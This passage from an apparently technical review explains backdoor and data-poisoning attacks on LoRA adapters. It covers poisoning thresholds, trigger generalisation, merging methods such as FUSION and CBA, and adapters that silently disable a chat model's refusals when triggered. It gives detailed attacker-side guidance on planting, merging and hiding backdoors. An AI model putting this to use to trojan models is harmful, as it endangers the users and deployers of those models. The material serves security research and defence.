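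People could not tell the adapters apart either. Thirty computer science graduate students who knew about poisoning attacks compared clean and POLISHED answers to ten ordinary questions and tried to pick out the poisoned model. They scored 0.41, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is always right. They slightly preferred the poisoned model on quality, with a score of 0.59, where 0.5 means no difference.

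### How much poison a backdoor needs

Lelle measured the threshold more finely in May 2026, using the injection filter described earlier. Lelle took copies of prompt injections, put the trigger in front, labeled them "benign", and added them to a clean training set of 546 examples, repeating the training with different numbers of copies. Most rows in the table below are averages of three runs with different random seeds, but the rows for 10 and 25 copies come from one run each.

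| Poisoned examples added | Relative to clean set | Attack success rate | Standard deviation | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8% | 2% | – | 96.6% |
| 15 | 2.7% | 31% | 9 points | 94.5% |
| 19 | 3.5% | 56% | 6 points | 95.4% |
| 22 | 4.0% | 69% | 22 points | 96.8% |
| 23 | 4.2% | 92% | 2 points | 95.7% |
| 25 | 4.6% | 100% | – | 95.7% |

Ten poisoned examples had no measurable effect, while 23 produced a reliable backdoor. Between 18 and 22, results varied widely between runs. Lelle attributes this to which injections the program happened to pick for poisoning, but each seed also changed the adapter's starting weights and the order of the training data, so the experiment can't separate the three possible causes. The variation is only a minor obstacle for an attacker, who can train several adapters, test them all and publish the one that works best.

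The 4.2% threshold is specific to this setup. On Qwen 2.5 7B, a larger model from the same family, 10 poisoned examples produced an average success rate of 85%, and 15 produced 96%. Dong and colleagues also found the larger LLaMA models easier to attack than the 7B version. But 25 examples on Llama 3.2 1B produced an average of only 71%, with one of the three runs below 31%. A longer trigger made of common words averaged 79% on the original Qwen model. Lelle kept the clean set the same size throughout, so the results don't show whether success depends on the share of poisoned examples or their number.

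#### The effect of rank

With 25 poisoned examples, the backdoor in Lelle's rank-8 adapters had an average success rate of 53%, while at ranks 16 and 32 it reached 100%. Ordinary accuracy was between 95% and 97% at every rank, so the lower rank weakened the backdoor without hurting the advertised task. The rank-16 figure comes from a single run, but the three-run averages of 92% with 23 examples and 94% with 24 make it believable. Lelle kept α fixed, so the multiplier α/r also changed, halving each time the rank doubled.

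An adapter with a rank as low as 8 can still contain a backdoor. All of Dong and colleagues' own adapters had rank 8, including the one that made ChatGLM2 name the invented drug in more than 90% of triggered answers. If a low-rank backdoor is unreliable, an attacker can add more poisoned examples or choose a higher rank.

### How far a trigger reaches beyond the exact phrase

An adapter trained on one trigger phrase may also react to many others. Lelle's trigger cited a particular section of an RFC, one of the numbered documents that define internet standards. Lelle expected the adapter to learn a general pattern, such as any technical authority followed by a section number, and tested this by putting 42 different phrases in front of the injections. The table shows how often the filter let the injections through after training with 25 poisoned examples. For Llama, it covers only the two runs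 in which the adapter learned the backdoor.

| Phrase placed before the injection | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| The exact trigger | 100% | 97% and 90% |
| Other RFC sections | 92% | 26% and 21% |
| Other standards, with section numbers | 20% | 48% and 43% |
| Random rare phrases | 3% | 22% and 19% |

The Qwen adapter reacted to almost any RFC citation, but rarely to other standards cited in the same form. Leaving out the section number made little difference. The backdoor reacted to a wider range of citations as it got stronger. With 20 poisoned examples, the exact phrase triggered it 53% of the time and other RFC sections only 26%.

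On Llama, the same training data produced a backdoor that depended on the first word of the trigger, a common preposition. Phrases that began with its letters activated the backdoor 84% to 90% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for other phrases. Even a nonsense phrase worked, because its long first word began with the same letters and the tokenizer split them off as the same token. Writing the exact trigger in capitals nearly disabled the backdoor. Lelle can't yet explain why the backdoor depended on different parts of the phrase in the two models.

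Lelle's longer trigger generalized much less to other phrases. Close variants still worked between 58% and 70% of the time on average, but no unrelated type of phrase worked more than 3% of the time. Dong and colleagues found that the trigger in a chat adapter they had made by merging weakened gradually when reworded. They tested 20 rewordings of this trigger, a polite request for more detail. Versions that kept the opening "Please" produced the planted link 81% of the time on average, while the rest, mostly phrased as questions, produced it 46% of the time.

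A broad trigger is convenient for the attacker, who doesn't have to get an exact phrase into a prompt, but it also makes accidental discovery more likely. Any message that began with that preposition could set off the Llama filter's backdoor, whereas users of the filter with the longer trigger would probably never see anything wrong.

### What theory says about low rank

Liang and colleagues tried to work out mathematically whether LoRA makes a model easier or harder to poison than full fine-tuning. Their main tool is the neural tangent kernel, which measures how strongly a training step on one example affects the model's output on another. For examples x and x′ it is the dot product of two gradients, this time gradients of the output F and not of the error:

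K(x, x′) = ∇F(x) · ∇F(x′)

Let h(x) be a layer's input vector when the model processes x. Under full fine-tuning, the layer's contribution to the kernel is h(x) · h(x′). Under LoRA it is Ah(x) · Ah(x′), because the adapter receives the input only through A. At rank 8, any difference between two inputs that lies outside the eight directions A picks up has no effect on this term. With the usual starting values for A, differences along those eight directions count about a third as much as they would under full fine-tuning.

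Poisoned examples should therefore change a model less under LoRA. Liang and colleagues argue that LoRA also leaves less room for a backdoor, which needs the clean and poisoned gradients to be nearly at right angles. That is harder to arrange with fewer directions. But they argue that LoRA is more vulnerable to untargeted poisoning, in which an attacker mislabels training examples just to make the model worse. That attack works best when the harmful gradients line up with the clean ones, and a low-rank adapter is less able to separate the two.

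Experiments by Liang and colleagues mostly match their theory. They trained BERT-large, an older language model, on six classification tasks, with five runs of each. Rank-8 LoRA did up to 30% better than full fine-tuning against backdoors, though the two were about equal on one task. LoRA did worse against wrong labels. Across ranks from 4 to 512, higher ranks made backdoors easier to plant and wrong labels less harmful. The theory assumes an infinitely wide network whose kernel stays constant during training, which real adapters only approximate. Contrary to one prediction, the spread of A's starting values hardly affected untargeted poisoning. Liang and colleagues suggest that this is because A changes during training.

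Dong and colleagues also found that the quality of their adapters' ordinary answers stayed almost level as the share of poisoned data rose, whereas earlier work on full fine-tuning had found that quality fell. They suspect that an adapter has too few trained parameters to change the model's general output much. Low rank may therefore make a backdoor harder to notice, though it may also make one harder to plant.

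Liang and colleagues recommend setting the rank as low as the task allows. This helps someone training their own adapter on data they don't fully trust. It helps much less with a downloaded adapter, because the uploader chose the rank and could check that the backdoor worked before posting it. A low rank in the configuration file is therefore not evidence that the adapter is clean.

### What a user sees on the advertised benchmark

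A user who runs only the advertised benchmark will probably see a normal score, since Lelle's clean and trojaned filters scored the same. Even when Lelle increased the poisoned examples from 25 to 50, the trojaned filter got only one more of the 116 test examples wrong.

A larger benchmark doesn't help much. If a trigger appears in one of every 10,000 ordinary inputs, a test with 500 questions has about a 5% chance of including it. If it did, one strange answer would lower the score by at most 0.2 percentage points. The user would have to read the individual answers to notice it.

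Choosing the adapter with the best score does not rule out a backdoor. Of the three coding adapters that Liu and colleagues tested in 2024, the one with the Biden backdoor scored highest.

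## Adding a backdoor to someone else's adapter without retraining it

An attacker can download a popular adapter that already has a useful skill, train a second adapter that holds only a backdoor, and merge the two by arithmetically combining their weights. They don't need the first adapter's training data, which most uploaders keep private, and they can merge the same backdoor adapter into other people's adapters. In the best published results, the merged adapter kept most of the original's skill and the backdoor worked more than 90% of the time. Other results are much worse for the attacker, and researchers disagree about why.

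### What merging does to the weights

Suppose one adapter changes a weight matrix by B₁A₁ and another changes the same matrix by B₂A₂. (The constants α/r are left out here, since anyone merging adapters can multiply them into the B matrices.) Adding both changes to the base model gives

W′ = W + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂

For an input x, the layer outputs Wx + B₁A₁x + B₂A₂x. Each adapter adds the same term it would add for that input if it were the only one loaded.

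However, an adapter file stores A and B separately, not their product. Adding the two A matrices together and the two B matrices together gives a different result:

(B₁ + B₂)(A₁ + A₂) = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁

The last two products are called cross terms. They connect what one adapter detects to what the other one writes.

Suppose the recipe adapter and the jam backdoor from earlier each have rank 1. The recipe adapter's A₁ responds to cooking notes, and its B₁ moves the output in a direction u that leads to a neat recipe. The backdoor's A₂ responds to the word "picnic", and its B₂ moves the output in a direction v that leads to Bramblewick jam. For an input x of ordinary notes, A₁x might be 4 and A₂x zero. Adding the products B₁A₁ and B₂A₂ moves the output by 4u, which gives a recipe without jam. Adding the A matrices and the B matrices separately, then multiplying the sums, moves it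 by (4 + 0)(u + v) = 4u + 4v, so the jam appears in every recipe.

Stacking avoids the cross terms by placing B₁ and B₂ side by side and A₁ on top of A₂. Multiplication then pairs each B with its own A and gives exactly B₁A₁ + B₂A₂. Stacking two rank-8 adapters produces an adapter with 16 rows in A and a rank of 16, or lower if some of the directions overlap. *LoRATK* (Liu et al.) gives a merging formula with cross terms, but a footnote says the merging was actually done by stacking because it is accurate.

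If the two adapters change different matrices, their weights don't need to be summed. An attacker can combine a backdoor in the feed-forward matrices with an adapter that changes only the query and value matrices by putting both sets of weights in one file.

Combining a backdoor adapter with a task adapter may not preserve both behaviours, even if it keeps both sets of weight changes. Each layer passes its output to the next, so a backdoor adapter that alters layer 3 also alters what the task adapter receives in layer 4. Only testing the combined adapter can show whether the skill and the backdoor both still work.

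If a merged adapter is a plain sum, a user who finds the original adapter can subtract its weight changes to isolate the backdoor adapter. The user can also load the original instead.

### FUSION: training a backdoor to excess

Merging tends to weaken an ordinary backdoor. The simplest backdoors that Dong and colleagues trained for LLaMA could, on their own, produce the attacker's link in nearly every triggered answer. They almost never produced it after being merged with benign adapters for the 7B model, as the earlier results on that model's fine-tuned variants showed.

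Dong and colleagues designed an attack called FUSION to survive this dilution. In ordinary poisoning, the adapter learns to write a whole answer that includes the planted sentence. When an example contains the trigger, FUSION trains the adapter only on errors in the planted sentence. If the recipe adapter's attacker used FUSION, the adapter would learn the sentence about jam from an example that mentioned a picnic, but not the recipe around it. The adapter still learns to give normal answers from examples without the trigger.

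A short period of this training produces what Dong and colleagues call an over-poisoned adapter. It links the trigger very strongly to the planted sentence, but it may also produce that sentence without the trigger. The attacker then adds the over-poisoned adapter to a benign one, whose training data they never see.

A simplified calculation shows how the benign adapter can remove the unwanted jam without removing the backdoor. A language model gives each possible continuation a score. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Suppose there are only two continuations, the jam sentence and an ordinary ending, with these invented scores:

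| Input | Adapters loaded | Jam score | Ordinary score | Chance of jam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No picnic | Over-poisoned only | 2 | 0 | 88% |
| No picnic | Both | 2 | 5 | 5% |
| Picnic | Both | 10 | 5 | 99% |

The benign adapter adds 5 to the ordinary ending in both cases, which is enough to outweigh the weak false signal but not the strong one from the trigger. Dong and colleagues offer this argument as the intuition behind the method. They apply it to attention, where the model also uses softmax to decide how much weight to give each earlier piece of text.

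The measured results fit the intuition. FUSION's highest false trigger rate in any setting was 0.39%. The next table shows how often the link appeared in triggered answers after merging. Each range covers four benign modules (Guanaco, Vicuna, Alpaca and LongForm). Both attacks put the trigger and the link at the end.

| LLaMA model | Ordinary backdoor | FUSION |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | 0–1% | 80–99.8% |
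| 13B | 20–33% | 90–99.6% |
| 33B | 26–92% | 99.6–100% |

The Alpaca and LongForm adapters came from Hugging Face and had rank 64, while the backdoor adapters had rank 8. A backdoor can therefore survive merging with an adapter of much higher rank.

General quality held up fairly well. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, scores fell by at most 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4 also compared the 33B model's answers with GPT-3.5's on the same 80 questions as before. With clean Vicuna, the model won 44 comparisons and lost 19. After Dong and colleagues added a backdoor adapter trained on data that was 30% poisoned, it won 42 and lost 24.

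Backdoor adapters trained with a low share of poisoned data had a more visible fault. They needed longer training and memorised more of their multilingual dataset. With 1% poisoned data, 47% of the merged 33B model's ordinary answers contained more than one language, compared with 20% for the base model. A user might well notice the mixed languages but would have no particular reason to suspect a backdoor.

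Dong and colleagues trained the backdoor adapters on general instructions, and all four benign modules were also for following general instructions. Liu and colleagues object that the backdoor adapters and benign modules were therefore already well matched. They also point out that Dong and colleagues tested general knowledge and truthfulness, but not whether a merged adapter keeps a specialised skill such as coding. An attacker who relies on such a skill to attract downloads needs to know whether it survives the merge.

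### Where in the adapter the backdoor is

Liu and colleagues looked for a single backdoor adapter that an attacker could merge into task adapters with different target modules. They first trained a backdoor adapter that changed all the attention and feed-forward matrices of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Its backdoor made the model insult the user.

They then removed parts of this adapter and tested it again. Without the feed-forward matrices, the backdoor's success rate fell from 100% to 0%. It stayed at 100% when they removed any of the attention matrices, even all four types together. The experiment covered only one behaviour on one model, but the result matches the earlier removal tests on a Llama 2 maths adapter and on Lelle's injection filter, where the feed-forward part also mattered most.

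However, an adapter without feed-forward matrices can still contain a backdoor. Liu and colleagues mixed backdoor data into the training data for a commonsense adapter that changed only the query and value matrices, and the backdoor worked every time. The removal test shows where training put the backdoor when every type of matrix was available.

Which matrices the backdoor adapter changes matters more after merging. Liu and colleagues merged backdoor adapters with commonsense adapters that changed only the query and value matrices. The average success rate of the backdoor was 42% when the backdoor adapter also changed only query and value, and 96% when it changed only the feed-forward matrices. In the second case, the two adapters changed none of the same matrices, and the backdoor was in the part of the model where backdoors seem to form most easily.

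Backdoors survived merging more often when their planted answers were varied. Liu and colleagues took their training data from an existing benchmark, in which the planted insult was always the same short sentence. A backdoor adapter trained on this data worked almost perfectly alone, but when they merged it into task adapters with the same target modules, its average success rate was 0.6%. Replacing the fixed insult with many different ones raised the rate to 28%. For a backdoor that made the model refuse requests, varying the refusals raised the rate from 7% to 41%.

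This differs from Dong and colleagues' experience with ChatGLM2, where varied wording made a backdoor harder to learn, but their adapter had to learn the backdoor from about a hundred poisoned examples among many ordinary ones. Liu and colleagues' backdoor adapters had already learned theirs, and the difficulty was keeping it through a merge. Liu and colleagues suspect that a constant answer is unlike anything a language model normally trains on, but they did not test that explanation directly.

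### One backdoor adapter merged into many

With these findings, Liu and colleagues could train a feed-forward backdoor once and merge it into any task adapter for the same base model. They tested it with adapters for commonsense reasoning, answering medical exam questions and writing short Python programs, using five combinations of target modules and three backdoor behaviours (complying with harmful requests, insulting the user and refusing to help).

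The table gives the averages for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with the task score out of 100 followed by the backdoor's success rate. The "FUSION-style" backdoor adapter changed every type of matrix. For the last row, Liu and colleagues trained the task adapter further on the backdoor data instead of merging.

| Adapter | Commonsense | Medical | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task adapter alone | 87.5 | 65.0 | 43.7 |
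| Feed-forward merge | 84.8 / 95.8% | 62.7 / 98.0% | 34.9 / 99.6% |
| FUSION-style merge | 80.9 / 89.5% | 60.9 / 98.9% | 27.4 / 99.6% |
| Further training | 41.3 / 99.8% | 23.6 / 99.7% | 10.6 / 99.9% |

Further training on backdoor data could ruin the adapter's skills, depending on the behaviour being added. In a commonsense adapter that changed the query and value weights, the score stayed at 86 when the backdoor was compliance with harmful requests, but fell to 9 for insults and 4 for refusals, presumably because the model had begun to insult people or refuse requests on ordinary questions too. Merging took less compute and did much less damage.

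The feed-forward merge lowered the commonsense score by 2.7 points and the medicine score by 2.3. Llama scored 70.4 in commonsense without any adapter, so the merged adapter still provided most of the benefit a user would expect. The coding score fell more, by a fifth. The loss was smaller when the backdoor adapter had learned to react to three trigger phrases together instead of any one of them, with coding averaging 40.7.

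Most of the loss in commonsense came from one of the 15 settings behind the average, a refusal backdoor in an adapter that changed only query and key, where the score fell to 58. Without this setting, the average after a feed-forward merge would be 86.8, less than a point below the clean adapters. The query-and-key layout is also rare. Liu and colleagues found that 789 of the 796 LoRA adapters for this model used one of four other layouts.

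The average backdoor success rates may be too high, because for harmful requests Liu and colleagues counted any answer without a refusal as a success. A merge that weakened the model's safety in general would score well even if the trigger did nothing. They report false trigger rates of about 4%, but only for insults and refusals. They also trained the task adapters themselves instead of downloading them from a hub, and ran each experiment once.

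One tested adapter was closer to what hobbyists share. It imitates Sheldon Cooper from the sitcom *The Big Bang Theory*. Its role-play score was 26.8 before the feed-forward merge and 26.2 after, and the backdoor worked 96% of the time.

Merging in another adapter didn't remove the backdoor. Liu and colleagues took trojaned medical and coding adapters and merged each with a "safety adapter" that other researchers had designed to make a model less harmful. The backdoor's success rate fell from 99.6% to 90.6% in the medical adapter and to 98.5% in the coding adapter. Dilution is therefore not a dependable defence, although it did disable some of Dong and colleagues' ordinary backdoors.

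### Results on Mistral and Qwen

The feed-forward merge worked less well on other models. On Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3, it cut the medical score from 60.0 to 42.2. It also cut the coding score from 34.3 to 14.5, so few people would probably use the coding adapter.

On Qwen 2.5 14B Instruct, the model kept the skills, but the backdoor usually failed. Its success rate was about 1% in four of the five layouts and 98% in the fifth, where the task adapter changed every type of matrix. Liu and colleagues gave the backdoor adapter extra weight in that layout, so the layout itself may not explain the difference.

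Liu and colleagues recommend a fuller merge that also adds backdoor weights to attention matrices the task adapter does not modify, partly to make the combination of target modules look ordinary. On Qwen, this restored the success rate to about 98%.

The Qwen failure is hard to interpret. If the task adapter already changes all four types of attention matrix, the fuller merge has none left to fill, so it should be the same as the feed-forward merge. The two scored identically on Llama. On Qwen, the backdoor worked about 1% of the time with the feed-forward merge and about 98% with the fuller one, although Liu and colleagues list the same combination of modules for both. The failure could therefore come from the particular feed-forward adapter or the way they merged it, so it isn't good evidence that backdoors form somewhere else in Qwen.

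### Does FUSION damage the skill?

Liu and colleagues argue that FUSION is too unreliable for an attacker who wants to trojan many different adapters. Their averages give partial support to this:

| Model and skill | Task adapter alone | Fuller merge | FUSION-style merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, commonsense | 87.5 | 84.7 | 80.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, medical | 65.0 | 62.5 | 60.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, coding | 43.7 | 34.0 | 27.4 |
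| Llama 3.1 8B, role-play | 26.8 | 26.2 | 6.1 |
| Mistral 7B, commonsense | 86.2 | 85.5 | 85.4 |
| Mistral 7B, medical | 60.0 | 54.5 | 56.8 |
| Mistral 7B, coding | 34.3 | 24.6 | 29.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, medical | 71.6 | 71.5 | 71.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, coding | 55.9 | 53.1 | 38.1 |

The FUSION-style merge did badly in role-play and in coding on two of the three models. On Mistral, it kept more of the medical and coding skills than the fuller merge did, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their own method may be sensitive to the model family. On Qwen, the two methods were level in medicine. (The paper labels both of its summary tables for Qwen as coding results, but the scores in one of them match the medical results in the appendix.)

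Most of the commonsense gap on Llama also comes from one setting, the refusal backdoor in the query-and-key adapter. It did even more damage here, cutting the FUSION-style score to 11. Without that setting, the FUSION-style average would be 85.9, compared with 86.8 for the feed-forward merge.

A bigger problem with the comparison is that Liu and colleagues seem to have tested the choice of modules, and not Dong and colleagues' training method, which is meant to help FUSION survive dilution. They define a FUSION merge as one whose backdoor adapter changes every type of matrix. When the task adapter also changes every type, their FUSION-style merge and their plain merge have identical scores on all eight commonsense tests and for all three backdoors. If they had trained only one of the two backdoor adapters with Dong and colleagues' method, the scores would almost certainly differ somewhere.

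The evidence shows that merging a backdoor into every type of matrix can damage a specialised skill, but not that FUSION as Dong and colleagues designed it would do the same. Their own tests don't settle this because they didn't measure specialised skills.

### Results on newer models

Results for one base model may not hold for another. In 2026, Li and colleagues reran several published attacks under the same conditions on small recent models, including Qwen3 4B. One of the attacks, BadEdit, plants a backdoor without training by calculating changes to a few feed-forward matrices in the base model. BadEdit reported almost perfect success on GPT-2, a much older model. On Qwen3 4B, the attack succeeded 11% of the time when the task was classifying the sentiment of film reviews, and never when it was sorting news stories by topic.

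BadEdit changes the base model rather than an adapter, so this result doesn't show how well a merged adapter would work on Qwen3. Li and colleagues suggest that the additional layers in newer models may gradually dilute a change made in only two layers. A LoRA backdoor usually changes many layers, so it might avoid that problem. Across the attacks Li and colleagues tested, success depended heavily on the model and did not rise or fall steadily with its size. Liu and colleagues' results varied in a similar way across Llama, Mistral and Qwen 2.5.

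### Sparing the channels that matter to the task

Chen and colleagues' method, CBA, instead fits the backdoor to one particular public adapter. Because that adapter's training data is private, the attacker has a language model write questions for the task and the adapter answer them. The attacker keeps the questions that activate new parts of the adapter and uses them to generate more. This produced 330 examples for the safety judge described earlier and 1,520 for the chatbot.

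The attacker then poisons a large share of these examples. They merge the public adapter into the base model and use the examples to train the backdoor adapter on top of the merged model. The backdoor adapter therefore learns to work with the public adapter it will later be combined with.

The last step merges the two adapters channel by channel. Channels are the intermediate values between A and B, and some matter much more to the task than others. Chen and colleagues measure each channel's influence by changing its strength alone and recording how much the model's output changes on ordinary examples. They then rank the channels and merge the adapters, keeping more of the original weights in the most influential channels and using more of the backdoor's weights in the least influential.

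In a rank-8 recipe adapter, for example, two of the eight channels in a matrix might account for most of the adapter's ability to tidy up the notes. The merge would change those two only a little and put most of the jam backdoor into the other six. Unlike stacking, the merge keeps the original rank, so the new adapter has the same layout in its configuration file.

Chen and colleagues tested CBA on six public adapters. The table omits one, a generator of Russian satirical news, because they scored it on a different scale.

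| Adapter | Original task score | Task score after CBA | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety judge | 0.931 | 0.954 | 82% |
| Chatbot | 0.830 | 0.816 | 78% |
| Personal-data masking | 0.957 | 0.963 | 77% |
| Medical questions | 0.649 | 0.643 | 67% |
| Database queries | 0.936 | 0.931 | 94% |

The task scores, which include the safety judge's accuracy and the share of personal details that the masking adapter hides, barely changed. Two rose, and Chen and colleagues suggest that the merge strengthened channels important to the task. The safety judge's rise could equally be chance, since its scores are consistent with a test of 261 examples, where the difference would be six answers.

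#### How much the selection helps

The selective merge in Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack (CBA) contributes little to the attack's success rate. Chen and colleagues also merged the same pairs of adapters by plain weighted averaging, without ranking channels. On the four adapters they compared, averaging with a fairly heavy weight on the backdoor adapter gave success rates within two percentage points of CBA's. The advantage of sparing the important channels was a lower false trigger rate.

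Training the backdoor alongside the public adapter made more difference to success, at least for the safety judge. When Chen and colleagues kept the selective merge but trained the backdoor adapter in two simpler ways, the attack's success rate on the safety judge fell from 82% to 46% with one and 27% with the other. For the medical adapter, the full method succeeded 67% of the time and the simpler ones 66% and 45%, so one of them worked almost as well.

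The attacker can also adjust the balance between attack success and task performance after training. Chen and colleagues reversed the ranking so that the most influential channels received the most poison. This raised the attack's success rate on the chatbot from 78% to 94% but lowered the chatbot's task score from 0.816 to 0.715.

Chen and colleagues also tried training the public adapters further on the poisoned examples, much as Liu and colleagues did, but this time the adapters kept their skills. The safety judge's score didn't change, and the medical adapter's fell only from 0.649 to 0.640. The difference is probably because Chen and colleagues' data included ordinary examples of the task. Further training therefore doesn't always ruin an adapter, and an attacker who can generate reasonable task data can also use this method.

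#### FUSION on the same adapters

Chen and colleagues also tested a version of FUSION, and it did poorly:

| Adapter | FUSION-style attack success | CBA attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Safety judge | 55% | 82% |
| Chatbot | 64% | 78% |
| Personal-data masking | 31% | 77% |
| Medical questions | 21% | 67% |

The 21% for the medical adapter is far below the 80% to 100% that Dong and colleagues reported. The result also differs from that of Liu and colleagues, who found that the backdoor usually survived a FUSION-style merge while the skill got worse. Here, the backdoor mostly failed, and the medical score fell only from 0.649 to 0.628.

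Dong and colleagues used a fixed phrase as the trigger, while the medical adapter's trigger was a topic, which people can bring up in many different words. Chen and colleagues also call their version an adaptation. They describe training an adapter on poisoned data and adding it to the clean one, but don't mention the part of Dong and colleagues' training that ignores everything except the planted sentence. If they skipped that step, their version resembles the ordinary backdoors that Dong and colleagues found to be weak after merging.

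The low figure is therefore better evidence against simple addition than against FUSION. A fair comparison of the methods would require applying Dong and colleagues' original training to the same public adapters, with the same triggers, and measuring the skill and the backdoor together.

CBA is also harder to use on many adapters because it has to be tailored to each one. Every target needs new task examples, a new backdoor adapter and a new ranking of channels, so CBA suits an attacker who wants to trojan one popular adapter. The feed-forward merge needs one round of training for each base model, after which adding the backdoor to another adapter takes only arithmetic. That makes it better suited to an attacker who wants to upload hundreds of trojaned adapters.

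## Adapters that switch off a chat model's refusals

A trojaned adapter can switch off a chat model's refusals when a trigger appears and leave them on otherwise. In a newer version of the attack, each of two adapters leaves the refusals intact when loaded alone, but a model that loads both stops refusing. Anyone with an open model's weights can remove its refusals directly, so the hidden switch matters mostly to people who deploy a model without knowing about it, and to that model's users.

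### How a chat model learns to refuse

A language model that has only learned to predict text will usually comply with a harmful request. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to Llama 2 7B and to Meta's chat version of it (*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*). The original model gave harmful answers to 69% of them, and the chat version to almost none.

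Developers usually train a chat model to refuse by fine-tuning it on example refusals written by people, then using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the chat model is trained towards answers that the second model scores highly. According to *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026), this training makes harmful text less likely to appear but doesn't remove the model's ability to write it. An attacker's adapter therefore only has to make refusals less likely, without teaching the model anything dangerous.

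### Why the first words matter so much

A model chooses each token based on the ones before it, so the first few words of an answer affect the rest. Llama 2's chat version began 96% of its answers to the harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When Qi and colleagues made the base version start with "I apologize, but I cannot", its share of harmful answers fell from 69% to 2%, although nobody had trained it to refuse. When they made the chat version start with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it produced harmful content 42% of the time, rising to 57% with 40 tokens.

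The probability of a whole answer is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest given that token. If a harmful answer's first token has a probability of 0.5 and the rest follows with a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of 0.45. If safety training cuts the first token's probability to 0.001 but doesn't change the second probability, the total falls to 0.0009. The model looks safe, but if anything makes it start with that token, it still completes the harmful answer nine times out of ten. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment.

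*Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) gives three reasons why safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply. People tend to refuse at the start of a reply, so the training examples do too. Developers also penalise large departures from the original model, which favours changing only a few tokens. Finally, early tokens steer the rest of the answer, so changing them is an efficient way to change the whole. Qi and colleagues add that people rarely write examples that begin helping with a harmful request and then stop, so the model is given little training in stopping.

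Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, explain the same effect through gradients. If the model gives the correct next token a probability p, training raises that token's score in proportion to 1 − p. If the original model gives "I" a 5% chance of opening the reply to a harmful request, the increase is proportional to 0.95. Once the reply reads "I cannot fulfill your", the model may already give "request" a 98% chance, and the increase is proportional to only 0.02. Nearly all the learning happens at the start of the refusal because the original model already predicts the rest well.

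Lyu and colleagues assume in their proof that these later probabilities are close to 1. In their measurements on two Llama models, the probabilities rose sharply after the first few tokens but levelled off at around 0.5, so the real effect is probably weaker than in the proof. They also found that a short harmful passage inserted well into a refusal could make the rest of the answer harmful, so the opening words are an important weak point but not the only one.

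Refusal also seems to depend on a small part of a model. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) reviews research that traced it to a single direction in the model's activations, to about 50 attention heads in Llama models, and to as few as 5% of neurons. A LoRA adapter can change a model's weights in only a few directions, but that may be enough to switch off a behaviour this concentrated.

*ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still describes the safety training of current models as shallow. Qi and colleagues deepened it in Llama 2 by training on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. This cut the rate of harmful completions after a forced five-token opening from 42% to 3%. But the retrained model remained vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful examples, and someone making a trojaned adapter can fine-tune as much as they like.

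### A hidden switch compared with ordinary damage

Fine-tuning can quickly weaken a model's refusals on every input. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2's chat version on 100 harmful examples, its share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 88% after six training steps. In another test, they used a mix of 100 harmful requests paired with refusals and 100 that contained a trigger and were paired with harmful answers. They also fine-tuned the model on three ordinary datasets.

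| Fine-tuning data | Harmful answers without trigger | Harmful answers with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| Harmful examples | 88.9% | – |
| Backdoor examples | 7.6% | 90.9% |
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4% | – |
| Database queries | 15.4% | – |
| School maths problems | 3.3% | – |

A tester who didn't know the trigger would see only the middle column. There, the backdoored model looks safer than the two untampered models, which learned to summarise dialogues or write database queries. A limit of 10% harmful answers would reject both untampered models and accept the backdoored one. The backdoor was even less visible on Google's Gemma 7B, which gave 1.8% harmful answers before fine-tuning and 2.0% afterwards without the trigger. With the trigger, it gave 82%.

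Qi and colleagues studied fine-tuning in general, but similar switches work in LoRA adapters. Huo and colleagues trained maths adapters for two Llama models and a Mistral model, using five kinds of trigger. With the trigger, the adapted models complied with 74% to 78% of harmful requests on average, depending on the model. They also solved 60% to 72% of ordinary maths problems. Huo and colleagues don't report how often the adapted models complied with harmful requests without the trigger.

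They did find that the backdoor leaves a trace even without its trigger. They located each model's refusal direction by averaging its internal values over harmful prompts and subtracting the average over harmless ones. None of these prompts contained a trigger, but on Llama 3.1 8B, all five backdoored adapters turned this direction further from the base model's than a clean maths adapter did. The comparison included only one clean adapter, and ordinary fine-tuning that happens to weaken refusals might turn the direction too.

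Qi and colleagues also tested a training method that limits how far the first few tokens can change. It cut the Llama backdoor's success rate from 91% to 11%. A company that fine-tunes models for customers could use this method as a defense, but it can't help someone who downloads an already trained adapter.

### JailbreakLoRA: training the skill and the switch together

In *JailbreakLoRA*, Wei, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier attacks focused on the success rate and neglected the skills that attract users. Their method trains one adapter on several useful tasks and the hidden behaviour at the same time.

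These goals can interfere with each other in two ways. If one task has a much larger error than the others, it dominates the training. And a change to the weights that helps one task may hurt another. Wei and colleagues deal with the first problem by weighting each task's error, or loss, by its uncertainty. 满 (2026), in *基于大模型微调的后门攻击*, a Chinese lecture on backdoors in fine-tuned models, gives the general form:

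L = Σₙ [Lₙ/(2σₙ²) + log σₙ]

Here Lₙ is the loss on task n, and σₙ represents how uncertain the model's predictions on that task are. The formula comes from assuming that prediction errors follow a bell curve with variance σₙ². A large σₙ reduces the task's weight, while the log term stops training from making every σₙ very large.

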